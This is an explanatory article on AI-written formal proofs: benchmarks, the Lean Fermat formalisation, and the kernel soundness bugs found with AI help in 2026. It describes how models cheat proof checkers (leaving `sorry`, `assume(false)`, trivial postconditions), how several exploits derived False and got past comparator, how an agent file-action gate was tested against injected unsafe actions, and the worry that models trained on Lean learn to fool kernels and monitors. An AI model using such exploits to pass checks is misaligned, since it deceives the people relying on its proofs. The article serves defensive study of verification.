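*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word vericoding for having a model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The model receives the specification and fills in the gaps left for the code and the proof. The verifier then derives the proof obligations and checks them. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total. It may change the program as well as the proof, so it can choose an algorithm that is easier to verify.

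Bursuc and colleagues run a script before the verifier to block three kinds of cheating. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so a model that leaves it in the file has not completed the proof. In Verus, a model can write `assume(false)`, which makes every later obligation vacuous, or replace the postcondition with one that is always true.

Newer systems give the model much more time and many more checks. Serbanuta and colleagues, at the company Asymptotic, allow an agent three hours and 40 official checks for each theorem, with unlimited runs of Lean between checks. The agent may not change the program or the statement, but it can return a theorem as false, with a reason. After a proof is accepted, the system rechecks it from scratch in a fresh copy of the project.

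One of their problems is a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result does not fit. The Rust code handles −2^31 separately before negating anything, which avoids the error that occurred in the absolute-value function. The Lean translation counts an overflow as a failure, so the theorem would be false without this special case.

The main part of the program is a loop that moves digits from one number to another. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind the agents, had to find an invariant for this loop. It chose that neither number is ever negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same answer. The proof was about 150 lines of Lean and took about two minutes and three official checks.

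### How often models succeed

In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine models on the usable ones.

| Tool | Tasks in the main test | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 27% |

People usually quote the last column, although no single model did that well. The comparison between tools is also uneven. Dafny's ordinary integers are unlimited, so the simple absolute-value proof goes through, while in Verus the model has to deal with overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly in Lean because their training had concentrated on mathematics instead of programs. In a sample of the successes that they inspected by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were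 mistranslated from the originals.

Results from a year later are much higher. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, contains 1,007 programming competition problems, each with a Rust program and a specification. In the benchmark's published results, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the programs correct in Verus when given only one attempt. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues restated all the problems in Lean as 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

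The 27% and 100% success rates in Lean, a year apart, are not directly comparable, because the vericoding models also had to write the programs and had far fewer attempts. A second experiment allows a fairer comparison. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Those Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but no Lean proofs of the theorems existed before the October run.

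Much smaller models can now also do this work. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest, for about 50 cents to a dollar each.

The specifications were already written, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how far the results carry over to their customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. The evidence that the Lean versions match the Rust programs comes from testing. The researchers ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs matched those of the originals every time. For 27 problems, they first had to rewrite part of the code or specification in a form the tools could handle.

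A verified program may still be useless in practice. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When the researchers converted the 52 programs to Python and ran the competition's own tests, only six passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time, two ran out of memory, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. The conversion to Python may account for some of the delay, but the specifications also set no limit on running time, so verification did not require a fast algorithm.

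### Mathematical proofs of millions of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a version of the repaired argument in Lean. According to Anthropic, this took 11 days and about six billion output tokens (word fragments).

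Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a result with 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code. The result is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the library it builds on. People occasionally set priorities, but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the lab involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove a theorem assuming the statements below it are true, while other agents work on those statements. Dozens of agents could therefore work in parallel.

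Under this arrangement, a false intermediate statement cannot make the final theorem wrong, because nobody can complete a proof of it, but agents may waste days on work that depends on it. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that it was true, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case.

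The platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved after checking each theorem separately, while assuming the theorems that each one depended on. Two theorems that relied on each other could therefore both have looked proved. The team still planned to recompile everything from source elsewhere, match each proof to its statement and confirm that no dependencies were circular.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, then compiled the code himself. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports that it passed, although on a machine with 96 cores it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about Fermat's theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He thinks it matters because machines could soon check the research literature in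 the same way, including papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was new mathematics, and finding it took far more computation. The company says its agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote the argument in Lean. Large projects do not always need a company's resources. Anthropic reports that researchers with three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

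### What a reader still has to inspect

A reader can know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without reading all 13 million lines of the proof, but needs to check the theorem's statement and every definition it uses. This is easy for Fermat because the statement mentions only whole numbers, powers and addition. If an agent had defined an advanced concept wrongly partway through the proof, the kernel would have accepted the theorem only if the whole argument worked with that definition. A program called a comparator also confirmed that the statement matches the one already in Mathlib.

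The Navier–Stokes statement takes more care, since it depends on formal definitions of a fluid's motion and what counts as a smooth solution. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In OpenAI's result the fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without that force. Someone who read only that the equations "can break down" might easily miss that the result involves an outside force.

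The reader should also check the axioms, which a proof assumes without proving. Lean has three standard ones, and a single command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows what can happen without this check. The security company wrote a bogus proof of the theorem, a few lines long, that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. It exploited a mismatch between Lean's definition of an operation and the compiled code for it. When a piece is cut out of a text at an impossibly distant position, the piece is empty by definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This made it possible to prove that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

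The trick used a command that accepts the result of compiled code as an extra axiom, not a fault in the kernel. That axiom appeared as a fourth entry in the proof's list of axioms. Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof with such an entry, and the full Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms.

People who want to reuse the Fermat proof's intermediate results have much more to inspect, because they have to read the statement of each result they use and all the definitions it depends on. AI agents wrote most of those definitions. The proof contains versions of several famous theorems, but only for the special cases it needed. According to Anthropic, the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

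## What a checked proof takes for granted

A reader of the Fermat proof can rely on the proof checker to verify nearly all of it, but only if the checker is correct. In 2026 people began using AI models to look for faults in proof checkers, and found quite a few.

### From the logic outwards

From the inside out, the trusted base of a Lean proof has these layers:

- The logic. Nobody should be able to derive a contradiction from the rules. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so trust in the rules has to come from outside them.
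- The kernel. The program that applies the rules has to apply them correctly.
- The axioms. A proof may assume more than the standard ones.
- The build process. Before the kernel sees a proof, other software loads the libraries and translates the source text into the kernel's own language.
- The compiler. If the proof is about a program, the machine instructions have to do what the source code says.
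- The runtime. This is the supporting code that every compiled program uses, for example to obtain memory.
- The surrounding code. The verified part usually sits inside a larger program that nobody has verified.

Even a checked proof of a theorem about numbers depends on the layers below the build process, because the kernel that checks it is itself a compiled program. The kernel uses a library called GMP to calculate with very large whole numbers. Since September 2026, Lean's developers have required GMP version 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions could cause Lean to produce wrong results in rare cases.

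The kernel matters most because it lets users distrust almost everything else in Lean. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, describes it as a minimal program that only checks proof terms, which are complete proofs with every step written out. Commands such as `split` and `omega` are separate programs that produce pieces of these terms. If a bug in `omega` produces a wrong piece, the kernel rejects it, so the user loses some time but doesn't prove anything false.

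A bug in the kernel can be much worse, because it may let the checker accept a false statement. Logicians call this a soundness bug. People usually demonstrate one by proving `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. A single proof of `False` is enough to "prove" any theorem, as was the contradiction in the bogus Fermat proof.

### Lean's ladder of checks

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean manual, recommends different checks depending on who wrote the proof. An honest author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes. Malicious code is written to mislead the reader, exploit bugs or take over the computer. The chapter treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if nobody intends harm, because a model that has learned to get proofs accepted may find a way to exploit a bug before it finds a valid proof.

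The simplest check is to look in the editor for the two blue check marks that appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They rule out an unfinished proof, a `sorry` in the theorem itself and accidental bugs in commands like `omega`. They still appear if a lemma the theorem relies on contains a `sorry`.

Listing the axioms a theorem depends on closes this gap. Lean turns every `sorry` and every unfinished proof into an axiom, so the command `#print axioms` reveals whether any step is missing from the theorem's proof or from the results it relies on. It also reveals any axiom an author added by hand, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

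Neither check protects against a library written to deceive. Lean users can extend the language, and their extensions can run any code while Lean builds the project. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay from September 2026, describes some of the ways to exploit this. An author can redefine the syntax for stating a theorem, so that the text on the screen doesn't mean what it appears to. An imported file can also write to the disk and replace parts of Lean itself.

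A tool called lean4checker catches simpler tricks by reading the files that a build produces and running every stored proof through the kernel again. This exposes theorems that an extension added without the kernel's approval, and bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has approved. However, lean4checker assumes that the stored files have a valid format, and a determined attacker could forge one that does not. It also runs after the build, so if the build has compromised the computer, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

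The strictest check, comparator, is for cases where someone has a strong reason to cheat, such as a competition with a large prize. It works as follows:

1. Someone the user trusts writes the theorem's statement separately, in a clean environment.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer from which the code should not be able to reach anything else.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which contains nothing that can run.
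4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of the data, passes the proofs through the kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the one written separately.

Comparator compares the exported statement, not the text on the screen, so redefining syntax does not help someone cheat. The user still has to trust the logic, the kernel, the sandbox, comparator's own code and whoever wrote the statement.

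A Lean proof can run compiled code for a long calculation and accept the result as an axiom. Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check such a proof, because they have no access to the compiler. The developers consider this use of compiled code reasonable in a few well-tested commands. If anyone may use it freely, the trusted base grows to include every place where a library replaces a definition with faster compiled code, since the code has to agree exactly with the definition.

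In September 2026, Trail of Bits published a bogus Fermat proof that exploited a mismatch in Lean. The proof relied on a fourth axiom, a sign that it was bogus. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing a new way to review code with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

### Proofs of False in 2026

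Unlike the bogus Fermat proof, some other cases in 2026 involved kernel faults. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 helped people find seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. In July, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel accepted certain definitions containing a stray variable, which had no meaning outside the place it came from. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which fixed the bug on 22 July, an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Such an attacker already had cruder ways to cheat, and comparator was not affected.

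The next case, which attracted far more attention, concerns the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey, accepted it.

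In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traced the fault to the kernel's handling of nested types, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles them by building a simpler auxiliary type, but in doing so it dropped some arguments without ever checking them, so an ill-formed expression in those arguments could go undetected.

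Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The "disproof" contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

Nobody could have triggered the kernel bug by accident in ordinary Lean code, because an earlier stage of the software catches the bad expression. Triggering it required sending the definition straight to the kernel. The bug still affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). In *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, the security company VulnCheck lists the bug as a medium-severity software vulnerability, scoring 6.8 out of 10.

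Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suspects that both bugs came to light in the same weeks because models had become strong enough to find them.

Further discoveries support his explanation. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) brought more repairs on 21 August, and on 14 September *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) closed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

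One of Selsam's bugs was in how the kernel cached equality checks. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, using a test that never accepts a false equality but sometimes misses a true one. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had found and combined them, so that A = B and B = C gave A = C, even where the test would have missed that equality. The result of a check therefore depended on which checks had come before, and a carefully constructed input could use this to derive a contradiction.

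Another bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory to determine when it can reuse the space. The counter had 32 bits. If it overflowed and wrapped round, Lean could reuse memory that was still in use, and the kernel would apply the right rules to corrupted data. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to construct a proof of `False`.

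| Fix released | Fault | Who found it | What still caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel accepted a stray variable | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel skipped arguments in nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 14 September | Kernel's answers depended on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda |
| 14 September | Kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not tell whether a statement was a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
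| 14 September | Counter overflowed in the runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

Lean4lean, in the fourth row, is a checker written in Lean by Mario Carneiro and others. It would not have been a better choice than nanoda overall, because it also had the bug with nested types.

### Independent checkers and quick repairs

De Moura concludes from the Collatz affair that checking with an independent kernel still works. The false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and a current copy of nanoda would have rejected it. He and his colleagues had a fix ready one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival prover Isabelle, commented on the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He explained that he was not writing to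 gloat, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other provers, and someone might find another monstrous one tomorrow.

A quick repair helps only once somebody reports the bug, and an attacker who keeps quiet can go on using it. But a Lean proof is a file, so after a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version to see whether they depended on the bug. With most security flaws, by contrast, an update does not undo a break-in that has already happened.

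Rechecking a proof also takes fairly little computation. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests Lean checkers against each other, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of computing time to check all of Mathlib. Nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest entry takes about one.

Breitner (2026) reported in February that the arena had five checkers, of which three were complete. By late November it listed 36, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, although some are variants of one another. The arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and several others gave the right answer every time. Nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs and declined to judge two of the valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. A perfect score shows only that a checker avoids the kinds of fault that the tests already cover.

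The arena also has 30 tests of corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject. They reflect a weakness in the innermost layer. Thomas, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, complains that Lean has no full mathematical description of its rules apart from whatever the kernel accepts. None of these corner cases is known to let anyone prove a false statement.

A second or third checker adds less protection than it would if checkers' mistakes were unrelated. In that case, three checkers that each missed one faulty proof in a hundred would all miss only one in a million. In practice, their mistakes are related. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argued that Lean needed external checkers again and offered one, but its code was derived from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena therefore warns that it probably shares some bugs with that kernel and is not independent. Nanoda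 uses a different approach, according to the Lean Kernel Arena, and still shared one of the September bugs.

The calculation also assumes that faulty proofs arise at random, but an attacker can search for a proof that fools every checker in use. The checkers do not need to share a bug, as long as a single file can exploit a bug in each. Kumar's "disproof" fooled two checkers this way. Fooling ten up-to-date checkers would be much harder, which is the best argument for the arena's variety of checkers.

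A more thorough defence is to verify the checker. Lean4lean's contributors are trying to prove that their code follows Lean's rules, and nested types are among the last parts left to cover. Kumar's company uses Candle, a verified checker that he helped to write. Breitner's lean-inductive-models avoids much of the difficulty by translating complicated types into simpler ones, which a simpler kernel could check. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the bug in the kernel's stored answers. None of these efforts can prove that the rules themselves are consistent, but the faults of 2026 were in the software, not the rules.

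*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes its coauthors' $256 bet on whether experts would spot a false proof that passed the checker. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it but take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed.

Max expects companies to train models heavily on Lean because a computer can grade the results, and such training often produces models that cheat. A model that learned to beat both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably fool people too. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the September bugs because someone told them to look or while trying to cheat in training.

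Thomas, who writes Lean extensions for a living, agrees that models will cheat and that more soundness bugs will appear, but he is counting on experts to detect the exploits. The exported proof is plain data, so experts can examine it in many ways without running any of the attacker's code, and an exploit that gets past the kernel tends to look odd when examined another way. For example, if someone writes out the ill-formed type from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error immediately. Thomas's main worry is that a model could bury a small exploit in 100 million lines.

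Everyone who reviewed the Collatz "disproof", including Claude, found the trick, but that does not settle the matter. Kumar had published it partly as a stunt to launch his company, and people are suspicious of a short refutation of a famous conjecture. A false proof of something that experts already believe would be harder to notice. Max can also win without any bug in Lean if the theorem's statement is subtly wrong. That may be his better chance, since people and models often misstate theorems.

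### Attacking a verified program

When the proof is about a program that people run, the outer layers matter as well. Gopinathan tested them in April 2026, before the Collatz affair, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! His target was lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written it in Lean and proved it correct on their own. One of the main theorems states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte:

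`decompress(compress(data)) = data`

Gopinathan had a Claude agent search the code for vulnerabilities. He first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that signs of verification would not lead the agent to give up early. He also removed an optional link to the original zlib, which is written in C.

The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It also used tools that detect improper access to memory, and wrote 48 files by hand based on known flaws in zlib. In total the program ran 105,823,818 times.

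The tools found no memory faults in the verified code, not even reads past the end of an array or uses of freed memory, which are common in compression software written in C. They did find two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n is close to the largest number that a 64-bit variable can hold, the sum wraps round to a small number. For n = 2^64 − 1, the runtime would reserve 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit. This is the same kind of mistake as in the 32-bit absolute-value function, but in code that every compiled Lean program shares. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

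The other bug was in lean-zip itself, in the archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that figure without comparing it with the actual size of the file. A tiny archive with an enormous figure made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the figure first.

The theorem above probably explains only part of the clean result for the verified code. It covers the decompressor only on files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, but the fuzzers sent other files, as an attacker would. The Lean language rules out many memory faults in any program, verified or not. The agent, which did not know that the code was verified, also credited Lean's type system. Fuzzers of this kind detect crashes and memory misuse but not wrong output, so they did not test the theorem's main claim.

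### Code that nobody has proved

An older test of the verified C compiler CompCert had a similar outcome. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and others tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. As Gopinathan recalls, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. Both cases suggest that proofs work well for the code they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the unverified code around it.

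Amazon's engineers planned for this division when they built Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. An error in such software could expose private data, but the software also has to be fast, and it is hard to prove things about fast code. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, explains how they combined proofs with tests:

1. They wrote a simple model of Cedar, first in Dafny and later in Lean, and proved properties of it. The model is a program that can run, though not the one customers use.
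2. An ordinary team wrote the production version in Rust, without proofs.
3. A program generates millions of random inputs and gives each one to both versions. Any difference means that one of them has a bug. This is called differential testing.
4. For parts of the production code that the model leaves out, other random tests check general properties.

Working on the proofs led the engineers to four bugs in the component that checks whether a policy is well formed. The two kinds of random testing found another 21. These counts don't measure the relative usefulness of the two methods, because differential testing needs the model to compare against and cannot find a mistake that both versions share. If the engineers had misunderstood a rule and written it the same wrong way twice, the two programs would have agreed on every input, whereas a failed proof can expose such a mistake.

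The link between the two versions is only as strong as the tests, which can miss a rare difference.

Vojdani demonstrates the method on the absolute-value function. The model is in Dafny, whose integers are unlimited, and the production version is a one-line Java function that Vojdani wrote using 32-bit integers. The two gave different results for one of 1,000 test inputs, −2,147,483,648. The model returned 2,147,483,648, and the Java function returned the input unchanged. If every 32-bit integer had been equally likely to be chosen, the chance of including that number would have been about one in four million, so the test program must have chosen extreme values more often.

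Each version is correct by its own standard, so someone has to decide what the function should promise. The programmer can forbid that input with a precondition, or weaken the postcondition so that the result is either at least zero or exactly −2,147,483,648. Java's library offers both choices, since `abs` returns the negative number and `absExact` raises an error.

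## Certificates for answers in ordinary language

Vojdani could compare two versions of the absolute-value function because both return numbers. Advice to a doctor has no reference version or complete specification, but developers can still make part of it checkable. Software splits the answer into individual claims, a model scores each claim against documents the system has retrieved, and fixed rules turn the scores into a verdict. The certificate records the claims, scores, rules and oracles so that a third party can repeat the calculation.

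### Counting contradictions as well as support

Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner in an answer that contains three claims. For each claim, a language model has scored how strongly the best passage in the retrieved documents supports it and how strongly the best opposing passage contradicts it. The numbers are invented, but the case follows Koomullil's kidney example.

| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Status |
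|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has an irregular heartbeat | 5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Supported |
| The patient should take the drug | 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Supported |
| The patient's kidney function is within the drug's range | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Contradicted |

A score that counts only support gives (5 + 4) / 10 = 90%. A system that releases answers with at least 80% support would release this one, although the drug's label contradicts the third claim. If an outdated leaflet supported that claim with a score of 0.75, the total would rise to 100%.

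Koomullil's rule gives each claim one of four statuses. Suppose support counts from 0.7 and contradiction from 0.5:

- Supported: only the support score reaches its threshold.
- Contradicted: only the contradiction score does.
- Contested: both do, as with the kidney claim once the leaflet turns up.
- Unknown: neither does.

The program releases an answer only if the supported claims carry enough of the total weight and the contradicted and contested claims together carry less than a set limit. With a limit of 5%, it blocks the example answer because its contradicted and contested claims carry 10%.

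The result depends heavily on the weights, which the model assigns in the same call that splits the answer. If the model had given the kidney claim a weight of 0.4, its share would have been 0.4 / 9.4, or 4.3%, and the answer would have passed. A limit of zero prevents this, but then one contradicted detail blocks even a long answer.

### From the model's judgement to a certificate

Koomullil's architecture, published in May 2026, draws a boundary between what models judge and what a proof checker can confirm:

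1. A model writes the answer, and a second call splits it into weighted claims. Software checks that the claims, when recombined, reduce to the same standard form as the answer. This makes it harder for the splitting step to lose an awkward claim.
2. A model scores each claim against the documents. Everything up to this point is on the model's side of the boundary.
3. On the other side, a deterministic calculation assigns the statuses, adds up the weights and applies the limits.
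4. The certificate, written in Lean, contains the scores, the results, proofs that the results follow from the scores, and a digest of the model's output.
5. An auditor recomputes the digest, runs Lean's kernel, lists the axioms and confirms that the answer matches the one in the certificate.

The auditor does not need the model's weights or prompts, and checking the certificate usually takes less than a second. Producing the certificate costs more than checking it. Koomullil roughly estimates the cost at 5 to 20 times that of an ordinary answer in the most demanding set-ups, but has not measured it.

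The main theorem states that if the program released an answer, the contradicted and contested claims were within the limit. The proof is almost immediate, because the certificate defines release by that condition. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same arithmetic, but Lean lets an outsider recheck the result and see exactly what it assumes.

Koomullil sorts the assumptions into four tiers:

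- Lean's three standard axioms.
- Known mathematical facts, such as standard inequalities, that the code assumes because nobody has yet connected it to proofs in Mathlib.
- Cryptographic assumptions, such as the one that digests rely on.
- Oracles, whether from models or from people.

Further work could remove the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions, but Koomullil expects the oracles to remain. The five oracles in the reference code are the assumptions that paraphrases keep their meaning, that the support scores are right, that the claims represent the answer faithfully, that the confidence given to each reasoning step is not too high, and that repeated samples from a model are independent. Koomullil specifies what evidence a company should keep for each. The support scores, for instance, need a test set labelled by experts, with a new test every month and after any change to the model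 or the documents. Koomullil does not consider a system auditable without such evidence, even when every certificate passes the kernel.

### Releasing part of an answer

An answer with one bad claim may still be useful. Koomullil therefore defines the largest certifiable part of an answer as the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every rule. Finding this set can be computationally hard when rules connect several claims, so ordinary software searches for it and the kernel checks the result.

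In the three-claim example, removing the kidney claim leaves the diagnosis and the recommendation to take the drug. This is arguably worse than the original answer, because the doctor no longer sees the claim that might have prompted a second look. The system also needs a rule that allows the recommendation only if the kidney claim is supported, which leaves only the diagnosis. The kernel can confirm that no heavier set of claims satisfies the rules, but someone who knows medicine has to think of the rule.

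In Koomullil's longer medical case, the final answer warns that the patient's kidney function is outside the label's range and suggests a lower dose or another drug. Removing claims can't add a warning, so some other component would have to write it, and the new text would need its own check.

### What the pilots measured

The proofs cover only the calculation, so Koomullil ran four small experiments to see how well the certificates work with real models. The first tested grounding, the comparison of claims with documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions from HotpotQA, a public collection in which many answers combine facts from several passages. Koomullil then had one claim altered in each of 300 answers, and a panel of three models judged by majority vote that 264 of them now contradicted the passages. Koomullil left another 203 answers unchanged.

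| Method | Altered answers caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Koomullil's four statuses | 100% | 6.4% |
| Contradiction score only | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Similarity between answer and passages | 100% | 26.6% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 29.2% | 26.1% |

Simply checking for contradictions seems to provide most of the benefit. The full method caught six more altered answers than the simple contradiction score, but it also blocked four more unaltered ones. It blocked 6.4% of unaltered answers under a lenient setting that required support for only half of an answer's weight, and 22.7% when the requirement was 90%. All six hypotheses passed, but this is weak evidence because Koomullil had reworded three of them after earlier runs.

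The test was probably easier than real use. GPT-5 scored the claims and was also part of the panel that chose the altered answers, so the test was less likely to include contradictions that GPT-5 tends to miss. The models also received the right passages, while a deployed system has to find them.

The next two pilots concerned that search. A retrieval system usually turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and looks for documents whose embeddings are close to the question's. A small change of wording may lead it to different documents. Koomullil's certificate lists some paraphrases of a question and records R, the greatest distance that any of them moves the embedding. If E(x) is the question's embedding, x′ a listed paraphrase and d a document's embedding scaled to length 1, then:

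`|E(x)·d − E(x′)·d| ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ R`

The products measure similarity. If a document's similarity exceeds the system's threshold by more than R, the system will also find that document for every listed paraphrase.

The theorem would hold even for a useless embedding that gave every text the same numbers. Koomullil therefore adds the premise that every listed paraphrase is closer to the original than any edit that changes its meaning. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits. The premise held for 30% of the questions with a commercial embedding model and 20% with an open one. Adding "not" changes the meaning with one word, while a faithful paraphrase can change most of the words, so the embedding often places the paraphrase further from the original.

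With 64 longer paragraphs, typically about 110 tokens, the premise held for 100% and 98%. Paraphrasing still changed the ten best-matching documents in 63% to 73% of cases, and the certificate was a poor predictor of which cases. It seems useful as evidence that an embedding separates meanings, but much less useful as a guarantee that paraphrasing won't change search results.

The last pilot tested a gate, a deterministic program that checks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. An agent based on GPT-5 tidied files in an isolated folder, and every action had preconditions, such as the user owning the file. Koomullil had planned to trick the agent with malicious instructions, but it refused over 95% of the time, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. This way, the test did not depend on the agent misbehaving.

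The gate blocked 12 of the 18 attacks (67%). A deny-list, which looks for forbidden patterns of text, blocked five (28%). Neither blocked any of six legitimate deletions and similar actions. With so few cases, the gate's true rate on attacks like these could be from about 44% to 89%. The result missed Koomullil's target of 95%. Five of the six attacks that got through the gate were deletions within the permitted number. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files did not mention age. Every action that passed met its preconditions, as the proof guarantees, so the failures came from a gap in the specification.

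### Numbers tied to a data source

Software can check numbers without using a model to interpret the text. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a method for systems that answer questions from databases such as the World Bank's. The database gives each figure an identifier, and the model must wrap the figure in a tag containing that identifier. The program that displays the answer then compares the number with the database and adds a "verified" mark if they match. The model cannot fake the mark by printing a tick, because the display program ignores such symbols.

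In Solatorio's example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The user sees a warning if the rule requires an exact match, but a rule that allows rounding to two decimal places would accept the number.

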